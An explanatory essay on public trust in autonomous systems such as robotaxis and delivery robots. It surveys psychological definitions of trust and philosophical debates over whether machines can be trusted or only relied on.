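# Public Trust in Autonomous Systems: What It Means and How It Is Studied

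## Autonomous systems, the people who meet them, and the basic terms

Researchers in psychology, engineering, design and philosophy study public trust in autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in changing surroundings without step-by-step human control, such as a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) or a robot that carries meals along the pavement. Public trust means a population's attitudes towards a kind of system and the companies and authorities behind it, as distinct from one person's trust in one machine. Most people who meet these machines have no training in how they work and no way to inspect them. Researchers therefore ask what trust means for these people, what it is based on, and whether the machines deserve it.

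A woman rides in a robotaxi for the first time, and a man crosses the street in front of it. She chose to ride in the car, while he would have crossed there whatever was coming. If the software misreads him, the car may hit him, and if it brakes too hard or swerves, she may be hurt too. Researchers call this openness to loss or harm "vulnerability". Both people are vulnerable, and neither can inspect the software to see how likely a mistake is.

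### Automation and autonomy

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a survey of the field's methods by researchers at George Mason University and the US Air Force Academy, takes its definition of automation from Parasuraman and Riley (1997): a machine, usually a computer, performs a function that a human used to perform. The survey's oldest example is the temperature regulator that Cornelis Drebbel invented in the 1620s. Autonomy adds self-governance. A regulator responds to temperature changes in one fixed way, whereas a robotaxi has to determine for itself whether a man at the kerb is about to step out, and how hard to brake if he does.

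Some researchers use a stricter definition. Hancock (2017), quoted in the same review, reserves autonomy for systems that learn from what they encounter and permanently change what they can do. A car whose software stayed fixed between updates would not qualify, however well it drove. For machines on the street, self-governance seems the more useful criterion, because passengers and pedestrians face much the same uncertainty whether or not the car is learning.

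Self-governance also comes in degrees. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a team that helps its cars remotely. Using California regulatory data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, put the number of stops for this help at 161,824 in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides. Passengers probably experience fewer, because nearly half of the fleet's miles had no rider aboard. If stops are equally frequent per mile with and without a rider, Hubbard's figures of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles and 4.25 miles per ride imply that a passenger would experience one on about 2 rides in 100. So the woman in the back seat is very likely, but not certainly, depending on the software alone to drive her.

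### What the public meets in late 2026

Waymo opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Las Vegas followed within two weeks, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, though the company still had no permit for its planned London service. Hubbard gives a September total of 1,528,823 rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day. Munich is due to follow towards the end of 2027. In *Servus München* (2026), Waymo's announcement of the plan, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana calls earning the community's trust "our top priority", which leaves open what would count as earning it.

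The expansion has not gone smoothly. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November, and a day later another had tried to pass police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. The department called the freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo said the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides in all its markets and said its remaining service, on surface streets, amounted to more than half a million trips a week.

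Delivery robots are smaller and slower, and people can encounter one without having ordered anything. Serve Robotics had roughly 2,050 of them in 44 US cities at the end of March 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold*). Delivery robots are also common on university campuses. At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year (Axios, 2026, *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus*).

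Hardly anyone has lived with a humanoid home robot yet, so few opinions of them can rest on that experience. The best-publicised is 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, according to Merritt (2026) in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company has begun full production in Hayward, California, and plans to reach its first private customers by the end of 2026. Remote human operators will partly control the first robots, as eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* explains, so early owners will be giving strangers access to their homes.

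### Users, passengers, bystanders and citizens

A user gives the machine a task. The Ohio student who orders a pizza by robot is a user, and risks losing the order if the robot fails. A passenger rides inside the machine and so risks physical harm. The woman who hails the robotaxi is both a user and a passenger, while a friend who rides with her is only a passenger and may have had no part in choosing the service. The term "non-expert user" covers any of them who has no training in how the system works.

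A bystander shares a space with the machine without having chosen to use it. In *Trusting Autonomous Systems*, a review of research on this group, Hjemly and Alsos (2021) call bystanders "secondary users" and include pedestrians and a kayaker who meets a self-steering ferry in a canal. A passenger or operator may have a screen or a control room to consult, but Hjemly and Alsos point out that bystanders can learn what the machine is about to do only from how it behaves or from what its operator tells them. The harm to bystanders ranges from inconvenience to death. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports that a runner, Becca Ostien, filmed several robots blocking the pavement on her route. Hjemly and Alsos describe the first pedestrian death linked to self-driving technology, in Arizona in 2018, when the safety operator of a test car was watching a video instead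 of the road. They suggest that the operator's excessive trust in the system was one of several likely causes.

Citizens have a say in whether the system may operate at all, even if they live hundreds of miles from the nearest one. They usually exercise it through someone else, such as an elected official or a motor vehicle department. The man at the crossing is a citizen too, and his view of robotaxis as a policy may differ from how he acts at the kerb.

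Much of what researchers know about trust in machines comes from people outside these positions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* deals with operators, such as a bag screener using a detection tool, a pilot watching an autopilot, or one person supervising several unmanned vehicles. Hjemly and Alsos note that most studies cover buyers, main users or operators.

There are decent reasons to doubt that such findings carry over. An operator chooses between relying on the machine and relying on their own skill, and can often switch partway through the job. A robotaxi passenger's main choice is whether to get in, and she cannot take the wheel from the back seat. An operator also gains experience of the machine's successes and failures. A passenger on her first ride has no such experience, so her trust will have to depend more on her general readiness to trust and on what she has heard. The stakes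 differ as well. In one experiment that the review lists, participants ran pasteurisation controls for a performance bonus, and in another they planned convoy routes under threat of a simulated attack.

The role seems to matter even among people who work with machines. The review cites Walliser and colleagues (2019), who found that supervising a machine and sharing a team with one were distinctly different arrangements. None of this establishes how far lay people's trust differs from an operator's, and some results may well transfer. But researchers would need to test a finding about pilots on passengers before assuming it applies to them.

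### Two definitions of trust, and its grounds

Most research starts from one of two definitions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between people in organisations as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing. Lee and See (2004) defined trust in machines as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their psychology review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe willingness to be vulnerable as the usual understanding of trust in their field, and Lee and See's definition as one of the most cited for AI.

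The two definitions overlap a good deal. Both require that something is at stake and that the outcome is in doubt; a passenger who knew for certain what the car would do would not need to trust it. They differ in what they require of the trusting person. Lee and See require an attitude about what the car will do, which the woman could hold while still too frightened to get in, whereas Mayer and colleagues require the willingness itself.

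Neither definition fits the bystander very well. The car is not helping the pedestrian achieve any goal of his, unless staying unhurt counts as one. He is exposed to its actions, as Mayer's definition requires, but "willingness" is a strange word for a risk that arrived on his street without his asking. One can stretch either definition to cover him, and researchers who study pedestrians have to. (Philosophers have a different complaint, that trust between people involves more than relying on them, and that these definitions may leave the extra part out.)

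Mayer and colleagues also proposed three grounds on which people judge whether someone deserves trust. Ability is skill and competence, benevolence is how closely the other's motives match one's own interests, and integrity is adherence to principles one finds acceptable. Lee and See adapted these for machines by replacing ability with performance (how well the machine is doing its job), integrity with process (how it works and the algorithm behind it), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it).

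On the robotaxi, performance is the easiest to judge, because people can see whether the car stops for them and stays out of roadworks. Process is harder for anyone without training, because they cannot see the algorithm. A passenger can notice that the car keeps to the speed limit, but not why it does. Purpose depends on the company, since a car has no motives towards the man on the crossing. The question is then what Waymo wants, and whether it would give up some speed or revenue to keep him safe. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* acknowledges that this part of Mayer's model carries over least well from people to machines.

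Later researchers have regrouped the grounds for trust into two types, which Everett and colleagues adopt. Performance trust is trust that a system is capable and reliable. Moral trust is trust that it is honest, well-meaning or ethical, and a person can have this trust in a machine even if it has no morals.

### From trustworthiness to behaviour

A system's trustworthiness consists of the features that make trust in it deserved. Perceived trustworthiness is how far a given person judges those features to be present. Everett and colleagues use this distinction to extend Mayer's model into a chain in which actual trustworthiness contributes to perceived trustworthiness, which leads to an attitude of trust and then to trusting behaviour. They add that this is "far from a rule", and there are many opportunities for it to fail with the robotaxi.

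People can misjudge how well an autonomous car drives. Someone who had a smooth trip down US 101 on 4 November 2026 had good reason, from that trip, to think the car competent on freeways. A week later the state's ban took effect, based on evidence that no single passenger could have gathered. People can also judge the cars too harshly. In the quarter before the ban, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, counting any contact however slight, which Hubbard notes is the lowest rate of the seven quarters with comparable data. Someone who has heard only about the ban might conclude that the cars are getting worse everywhere.

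Everett and colleagues stress that people form these impressions from limited cues. An official at Bowling Green State University told Axios that its new delivery robots should be safer than the old ones because they share their technology with Avride's robotaxis in Texas. That may be right, but it is an inference from the shared technology rather than from the robots' record on that campus. The problem is worse for pedestrians. Hjemly and Alsos observe that people about to cross tend to look for eye contact with the driver, and that the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car may be a passenger with no control over it. A nod from that passenger is no evidence that the car will stop. Explaining the software better might not help either, since Everett and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether making AI systems interpretable raises trust in them.

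Our passenger may judge the car trustworthy and still not trust it. Some researchers doubt that the two are worth separating, but Everett and colleagues report that ratings of an AI system's ability do not perfectly match ratings of trust in it. One reason is what Mayer called propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that comes from culture, personality and past experience. Another is emotion, since the passenger may accept every statistic about the car and still feel reluctant to get in. Propensity matters less as experience with a system builds up, so the gap between judging and trusting is probably widest on a first ride.

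People's behaviour does not always match their trust in a system. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, perhaps because they were anxious or thought the risk too high. In one cross-cultural study, by contrast, people reported less trust in AI than in human moral advisers, yet shifted their judgements about as much on the advice of either. A woman who distrusts robotaxis may take one at two in the morning because nothing else is running. A pedestrian may step out in front of a robotaxi because it has already stopped, or because he has not noticed that it has no driver.

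Half a million trips a week therefore cannot establish whether the public trusts Waymo. The trips show reliance, which is acting on the supposition that the car will do what one needs, whatever one feels about it. They do not show whether that reliance is well calibrated, meaning matched to how trustworthy the cars are, and they leave out everyone who did not ride. For citizens, the relevant behaviour is acceptance, a willingness to let the system operate. Someone may raise no objection to a robotaxi permit because they trust the cars, because they trust the regulator to withdraw the permit if necessary, or because they have never thought about it. The permit alone is not evidence of which reason applies.

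## How trust differs from reliance between people

Most philosophers hold that trusting a person involves more than relying on them. The modern debate about what more it involves largely began with *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986). Baier's example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours reportedly set their clocks by them. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were only using his habits to tell the time.

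Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, uses two cases to illustrate the difference between reliance and trust. A colleague walks past a lecturer's door every day at five to noon, and the lecturer starts using this as his signal to leave for class. If she fails to appear one day, he may be late, but he has no grounds for complaint. If she had promised to knock on his door and did not, he may also be late, but he would feel betrayed and have grounds to blame her.

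Philosophers have mostly followed Baier in treating the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust, and have then asked what makes feeling betrayed appropriate. This test is rough. An electrician who works carefully but makes an honest mistake has failed a customer's trust, but "betrayal" is too strong a word, though Baier's own phrase, "betrayed, or at least let down", leaves room for milder cases. Betrayal can also happen without trust. The philosopher Katherine Hawley gave the example of Jesus, who knew that Judas would betray him and so could not have trusted him. The test is therefore better for identifying cases that need explaining than for defining trust.

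Some social scientists do not distinguish trust from reliance. Diego Gambetta defined trust as the probability that one person assigns to another person doing something that affects them. By that definition, Kant's neighbours trusted him, since they thought it very likely that he would walk past on time. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a philosophical manuscript, objects that any motive strong enough to produce the expected action, including fear, vanity and habit, would then make a person trustworthy. A category that broad explains very little and does not show how to make people more trustworthy.

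### Goodwill and the participant stance

Baier defines trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. More exactly, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their ill will, or lack of goodwill, without expecting either. Her best example is a food shop where somebody has poisoned goods on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to shop still rely on the shop, and they may count on a new security guard to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them to leave the food alone. They might still trust the shopkeeper if they think he wants them unharmed and is not only protecting his profits.

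Karen Jones (1996) kept goodwill in her account of trust but treated trust as a matter of feeling. On her early account, trusting someone means being optimistic about their goodwill and competence, which affects how one interprets their actions. It "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When a trusted friend is late, for example, one thinks of traffic before contempt. Jones acknowledged that interpreting people selectively makes one easier to fool.

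Relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust her. Onora O'Neill's example of a doctor suggests that trust does not require relying on goodwill either. A patient can trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, without expecting her to feel goodwill towards him.

Defenders of the goodwill account can answer O'Neill by defining goodwill more broadly. Jones's 1996 account allowed it to rest on honesty or conscientiousness as well as on friendly feelings, and a professional doctor is conscientious. But *From Trust to Trustworthiness* argues that goodwill then becomes a "catch all" for any decent motive, whether or not the motive has anything to do with the person who trusts. This seems a serious problem, because defining goodwill as warmth leaves out the doctor, while a definition that includes any good motive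 no longer explains much about what trust adds to reliance.

Richard Holton (1994) explained trust through the attitude of the person who trusts. He borrowed P. F. Strawson's idea of a participant stance, in which we treat others as people we can resent or thank rather than as things to predict and manage. Holton held that trusting someone to do something means relying on them to do it from this stance, ready to feel betrayed if they don't and perhaps grateful if they do. On this account, the trickster does not trust his victim, because he is managing him. A patient can trust the doctor however cool she is, because the patient can still hold her responsible. Holton gives the example of a climber who can take either a rope or a partner's hand and thinks them equally reliable. Taking the hand involves trust, and it brings the two climbers a little closer.

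One of Hawley's examples, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, raises a problem for this account, though she used it to support her own. A colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities, and someone else comes to rely on her leftovers. He may well regard her as a responsible person and be grateful for the food, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed on the day she packs the right amount. Holton could consistently reply that the man does not trust her because he is not ready to feel betrayed. But this does not explain why feeling betrayed would be out of place here and not after a broken promise.

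*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a different puzzle for the view that trust is a kind of reliance. We can rely on someone for practical reasons, but such reasons do not seem to produce trust. If a friend offers me £50 to let a stranger drive me home, the money gives me a reason to get into the car, but it does not make me trust the stranger. Baier similarly observes that most adults cannot obey the words "Trust me!" at will.

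### Being counted on, and being committed

By 2012 Jones had shifted focus from goodwill to a trustworthy person's reasons for acting. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* sets out the same view in detail. On this view, a person is trustworthy towards someone in a particular area of life if she is competent in that area and would treat his counting on her as a compelling reason to act. An emergency can outweigh a compelling reason, but a minor inconvenience cannot. To trust her is to expect her to respond this way.

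This explains why such different motives can make people trustworthy. A friend's affection and a doctor's conscientiousness both lead them to care that someone is counting on them. Fear does not, and the manuscript includes a way to check this, which is to suppose that the frightened person faces no prospect of punishment on one occasion. She would then have no reason to do what she is being counted on to do, because the other person's needs mattered to her only as a guide to avoiding punishment.

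In *Trust and Testimony*, which is about trust in what people tell us, Nickel (2012) argues that this kind of responsiveness is not essential to trust. A woman who tells everyone the truth on principle, whether or not anyone is counting on her, seems as trustworthy as one who tells the truth because her listener depends on her.

Defining trust by responsiveness may also place obligations on people who never agreed to them. Suppose Kant's neighbours had told him that they set their clocks by him and expected him to get up on time for their sake. They would have been counting on him to respond to their dependence, which looks like trust on Jones's account. But if he had stayed in bed, they would have had little right to feel betrayed.

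On Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment. Their motive does not matter. Kant had no commitment to his neighbours, whereas the colleague who promised to knock had one to the lecturer. The commitment can also be implicit. Hawley changes the lunch example so that the two colleagues enjoy eating together, and one describes what she plans to bring the next day while the other says how much he is looking forward to it. She has not explicitly promised to bring the food, but he can reasonably expect an apology if she turns up without it.

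The strongest point in favour of this account may be that it explains how not trusting someone differs from distrusting them. Jones noted in 1996 that there is "a neutral space" between the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* records. Hawley later explained this space by arguing that to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and not to rely on them to meet it. The man who has never expected lunch from his colleague does not rely on her for it, but it would be unfair to say he distrusts her, because she has no commitment to feed him. He would distrust her if she had agreed to bring lunch and he packed his own in case she forgot.

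Hawley's definition has trouble with people who have no alternative. Kirton (2018) argues in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* that distrust is wariness, and that a person can be wary of someone while still relying on them. The customers of the shop with the poisoned food believe that the shop has a commitment to sell safe food, and they keep buying and eating its food because they must. The definition seems to count this as trust, although it is close to Baier's example of trust that has ended. A defender could reply that a customer who inspects every seal is relying on her own inspection and not on the shop. But this reply doesn't cover customers who worry about the food and eat it without inspecting it.

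Kirton also argues that accounts of trust which add something to reliance leave no room for uncertainty about whether to trust. A man may know that a builder has agreed to come on Tuesday and have no idea whether to trust him. He has to stay at home or go out, so he will either rely on the builder or not, but his choice does not show that he has made up his mind about the builder. Commitment still seems the best explanation of when people are entitled to feel betrayed, but it is less convincing as a description of the truster's state of mind.

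### Trust and self-interest

Russell Hardin thought that the right kind of self-interest was enough for trust. On his "encapsulated interest" account, I trust you when I believe that you have an interest in taking my interests into account, typically because you want our relationship to continue. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* quotes Hawley's illustration. If I trust you to look after my vase, I assume that keeping it safe has become one of your interests because you want to stay on good terms with me. The account works best for repeated dealings. For example, a garage that wants a customer to return has a good reason not to invent repairs.

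Critics say this is only reliance, and they use an example that Hardin himself took from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer have an arrangement to use army funds for personal gain. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies there was ever an arrangement. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* argues that Trifonov never treated the officer's dependence as a reason to act. He was pursuing his own advantage, which for a time happened to require doing what the officer expected.

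Hardin can reply that, on his account, the officer should have stopped trusting Trifonov as soon as they had no more business together. His account also distinguishes trust from some kinds of reliance. It does not count Kant's neighbours as trusting him, because Kant did not walk past on time to stay on good terms with them. But it does count cases where a person is only calculating, and calculation is one of the things the betrayal test was meant to separate from trust. Hawley pointed out that the account also has difficulty with distrust, since most strangers have no interest in a continuing relationship with us, and we do not distrust them all for that reason.

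### Trusting someone to do what?

The examples so far have all involved trusting someone to do something specific. Philosophers call this three-place trust because it relates the person who trusts, the person they trust, and a task, as in "A trusts B to do X". Baier's version replaces the task with a valued thing, so A trusts B *with* C. The third place matters because trust in one respect does not carry over to others. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, gives the example of someone who trusts a bus driver to drop him in the centre of town, but not to give him financial advice.

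Baier adds that the trusted person usually has some discretion. Parents let a babysitter decide much of how to look after their child. If he paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it, because nobody entrusted him with the decor. The more discretion someone has, the harder it is to tell whether they have failed. A customer may not know whether a plumber chose a sensible way to clear the drain, which also makes it easier for a dishonest plumber to conceal what he has done.

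Most philosophers take three-place trust to be basic. Hawley, for example, defined trusting a person in general as relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have. Paul Faulkner disagrees because infants seem to trust their mothers without having any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, arguing that nobody would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for her performance of some task. Simpson accepts that there are two kinds of trust, citing ordinary speech. "Aisha relies on Brett" makes a listener want to ask what for, but "Aisha trusts Brett" is complete. That seems right for friends and family, but general trust has much less to be about when one knows a stranger only through his job.

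### Whether trust is a belief, and whether it survives checking

Hardin regarded "I trust you" and "I believe you are trustworthy" as equivalent. If he was right, the gap that Everett and colleagues describe between perceived trustworthiness and trust does not exist. One argument for his view is that belief separates trust from wishful thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a person who lends £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repaying debts. She may hope he will pay her back this time, but if she does not believe he will, it is odd to say that she trusts him to.

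Other cases suggest that people can trust someone without believing that person is trustworthy. Holton describes a shopkeeper who puts a man convicted of petty theft in charge of the till. She lacks good evidence that he will be honest, and trusts him partly to give him a way back into society. Pamela Hieronymi replies that people like the shopkeeper are only acting as if they trusted. A second argument is that beliefs should follow the evidence, but loyalty sometimes requires people to keep trusting a friend despite evidence against them. In *Middlemarch*, which Simpson discusses, Dorothea insists that her friend Lydgate is innocent despite plausible rumours that he took a bribe, and she would be a worse friend if she suspended judgement.

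Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. Predictive trust means relying on another person and believing that they will do what is expected. If they don't, the person who trusted them is only disappointed. Affective trust adds the expectation that they *ought* to do it, and this kind of trust can be betrayed. Simpson thinks the search for a single attitude is misguided because people use the word "trust" for several, but he still argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. These distinctions matter for research because two people who both say "I trust him" may be reporting different states of mind.

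A related dispute is whether someone can trust a person while checking on them. If a woman trusts her son to drive straight home from work but then secretly follows him the whole way, she seems to have stopped trusting him. But she can still trust him if she buys extra insurance before lending him the car, because the insurance reduces what she would lose in a crash without putting him under surveillance.

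Baier's often-quoted remark that trust is "a fragile plant" which may not survive inspection of its roots is about examining *why* each person relies on the other. She was more relaxed about keeping watch on the other person. She describes a husband who suspects that his wife has motives for undermining him, and says that he can sensibly go on trusting her while becoming more vigilant, as long as he leaves her some discretion and thinks she has some goodwill. If he concludes that only the fear of punishment keeps her in line, he is relying on his threats. Baier thought there was something morally rotten in such a relationship well before that point, since it already depended partly on threats.

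Nguyen describes trust as a settled disposition not to question whether someone or something will prove reliable, which is more directly opposed to checking. Even this form of trust allows occasional doubt, because a disposition can lapse briefly without disappearing. Some checking is therefore compatible with trust on either view. A passenger who glances at a map once during a taxi ride may well trust the driver, but one who follows every turn on her phone with a finger on the emergency button probably does not.

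### One taxi driver, five accounts

This passenger might be in an unfamiliar city late at night, trusting the driver to take her to her hotel safely and by a reasonable route. Under all five accounts, we can say that she relies on him and that he needs to be able to drive. The accounts differ on what else he needs, and therefore on whether a machine could take his place.

| Account | What her trust consists of | What it requires of the driver, besides competence |
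|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier; Jones in 1996) | She relies on his goodwill towards her; for Jones, she also feels optimistic about it. | Some goodwill towards her |
| Participant stance (Holton) | She relies on him as someone she can hold responsible, and would feel betrayed if he took a long route to raise the fare. | That he is the kind of being it makes sense to resent or thank |
| Responsiveness (Jones in 2012) | She expects him to be moved by the fact that she is counting on him. | The ability to recognise that she is counting on him, and a disposition to treat this as a compelling reason |
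| Commitment (Hawley) | She believes that he committed himself to the journey by accepting the fare, and relies on him to complete it. | A commitment to take her there, which he can keep from any motive |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | She believes that treating her well is in his own interest, perhaps because he wants her as a regular customer. | An interest of his own in serving hers, usually because he wants the relationship to continue |

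## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

If software replaces the taxi driver, the passenger can still rely on the taxi to get her to the hotel. But the software has no goodwill towards her and does not care that she is counting on it, and it makes little sense to resent it or thank it. The company that runs the car may have made her a commitment and may want her as a regular customer, but the car has not made the commitment and does not want her custom. On all five accounts, it is hard to see how she could trust the car itself, and some philosophers conclude that she cannot.

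The question became practical in 2019, when the European Commission's expert group on AI published its guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust the technology as well as the people and organisations behind it. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called this idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports a similar objection, that trusting an artefact is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is.

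### The case against trusting machines

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sets out the objection in detail. On what Ryan calls the rational account of trust, to trust someone is to predict, after weighing the evidence, that they will do what one needs. Affective accounts add that the trusted person acts from goodwill. Normative accounts add that they ought to do it and deserve blame if they don't. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

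1. Trust requires more than confidence that someone is competent and will perform. The trusted party must also be capable of betrayal, and this requires either goodwill that it could turn out to lack or an obligation that it could fail to meet.
2. Goodwill requires feelings, because a party that feels nothing cannot be moved by someone's dependence on it.
3. The relevant kind of obligation requires moral responsibility. The party has to understand what someone expects of it, be free to act otherwise, and deserve blame if it fails without good reason.
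4. AI systems have no feelings and no moral responsibility.
5. AI systems do fit the rational account, since people can be confident in them, judge them competent and be vulnerable to their failures. But the rational account describes only reliance.

It follows that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Ryan does not object, however, to trusting the engineers or the company, and discusses only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, such as driving software.

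Hardly anyone in this debate claims that driving software has feelings. Ryan grants that programmers can give a system goals and make it imitate emotional reactions, but holds that nothing the system does matters to it.

Responsibility is less straightforward, because a car that decides for itself when to brake seems to act. Ryan discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative. So the ability to make decisions does not seem to be enough to make a machine responsible.

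The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that people can have a "virtual" or "quasi" trust in a robot that seems to them to be a kind of social partner. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced because it may deceive people about what the robot can do.

The claim that the rational account describes only reliance is the more doubtful step. Ryan supports it with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and may call him reliable, but it would be odd for them to say they trust him. Ryan also cites Onora O'Neill, who observes that competent people who see the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still differ over whether to trust that person.

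These examples are good evidence that trust requires more than a prediction, but they do not show that the additional element has to be in the trusted party. It could be in the person who trusts, perhaps in what she pays attention to or what she thinks she is entitled to expect. In that case, it would not matter that the machine has no feelings. Several replies to Ryan take this approach.

Ryan also objects that talk of trust in AI may shift responsibility away from the people who make it. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan thinks this argument would suit manufacturers very well. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making caused a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car had acted autonomously. On this view, calling the car trustworthy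 makes that excuse easier to accept.

Ryan's prediction is about how people respond to a word, and there is some evidence against it. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) cites research in which people who thought AI could be assessed for trustworthiness were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. Regulators need not be misled either. After Waymo's cars drove into the closure on US 101, California restricted what the company could do, regardless of what its passengers were saying about trust. If Ryan's prediction is right, we have a reason to choose our words carefully, but it doesn't follow that trusting a machine is impossible.

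### Trusting the people behind the machine

Even if Ryan is right about machines, people who say they trust a machine may mean that they trust the people responsible for it. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, takes an example from Gloria Origgi, who holds that someone who trusts a bridge not to crumble is really trusting those who built it and those who have to maintain it. Nguyen reports a similar view from Sanford Goldberg, that someone who feels betrayed when their phone fails really feels betrayed by the manufacturer. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) uses the term "duality of trust" for relying on a technology while trusting its supplier. Ryan applies the same division to eBay, an example that Tavani and Buechner had used to argue that trust can extend to AI. Ryan argues that eBay's users rely on the website to work and trust the company to protect them from fraud.

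Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes engineers as people who "stand behind" what they design. They are like the director and author of a play, who stay off stage but take most of the responsibility and criticism. Nickel suggests looking at whom people blame after an accident to find out whom they had trusted. When a bridge near Quebec collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers, people lost confidence in its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and in engineers generally. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people seem to have distrusted companies and government oversight bodies as well as engineers, or instead of them.

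The people behind a robotaxi include the software engineers, the managers who decide where the cars may go, the staff who assist the cars remotely and the state officials who issue the permits. A passenger may never have thought about most of them, so it is a stretch to say that her trust in the car is really trust in them. She may be vaguely confident that somebody competent is in charge, but that is much less than the trust she might have in a driver.

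Nickel doubts that trust in machines can be explained entirely as trust in their makers. Nickel argues that we can trust someone to do something only if relying on them to do it is a real possibility. When a woman turns the key in her Honda, she relies on the ignition to fire, not on Honda's staff to start the car. So if she trusts that it will start, she must be trusting the car.

A driver who says she trusts her Honda to start could reasonably mean that she trusts the company to have built a car that starts. But this changes what she trusts someone to do, since Honda did its part when it made the car, and she needs the ignition to work this morning. Trust in the company is a more convincing explanation for a robotaxi, because the company is still operating the car during the ride. If the car stops and requests remote help, the passenger is relying on a person to act at that moment.

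Nguyen has two other objections. The first concerns machine learning, which can produce systems whose inner workings their makers do not understand. It would be a mistake to trust the makers to have understood such a system. But a passenger could still trust them to have tested it thoroughly and to take it off the road if it proves unsafe, so the objection seems to limit what she can trust them to do without ruling out trust.

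The other objection uses the example of a climber who finds an old rope in her garage. The manufacturer's intentions are not much help in deciding whether to trust it, because she needs to know whether this rope is still sound after everything she has put it through. The same would be true of a second-hand household robot. It is less true of a robotaxi, since the company maintains the car and is responsible for knowing what has happened to it. A passenger who wonders whether a particular Waymo car is safe is therefore partly wondering whether Waymo has met those responsibilities.

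Trust in the makers explains more of people's trust in a robotaxi than in a rope, and it may be most of what some passengers mean when they say they trust the car. But Nickel points out that the explanation applies just as well to buses and banisters. If it were complete, trusting a machine that makes its own decisions would not be distinctive.

### Relying without a second thought

According to Nguyen, trust differs from mere reliance because the person who trusts has a settled disposition not to question. Someone who trusts a rope to hold is disposed both to accept straight away that it will hold and to resist reopening the question. Nguyen compares this with Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person who resolves to stop smoking intends both to stop and not to let herself be talked out of it. We need such dispositions because we cannot think about everything at once.

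Most people walk along a pavement while thinking about something else. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they look carefully before each step. They rely on the ground in both places because they have nothing else to stand on, but on Nguyen's account they trust only the pavement.

Nguyen regards a climber's growing ease with her rope as a change from mere reliance to trust. A beginner halfway up a wall already depends on the rope for her life, and she may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use, but she can't stop worrying about it. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has them climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off repeatedly until they are bored. By then they no longer think about the rope and can concentrate on the climb.

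Nguyen also describes losing this kind of trust. Another driver lost control on a narrow country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen would have judged the average driver to be as considerate as before. Nguyen also went on relying on other drivers just as much, but could no longer do so without constant suspicion. This seems a real psychological change, yet an observer could not detect it from Nguyen's beliefs about other drivers or from a record of Nguyen's journeys.

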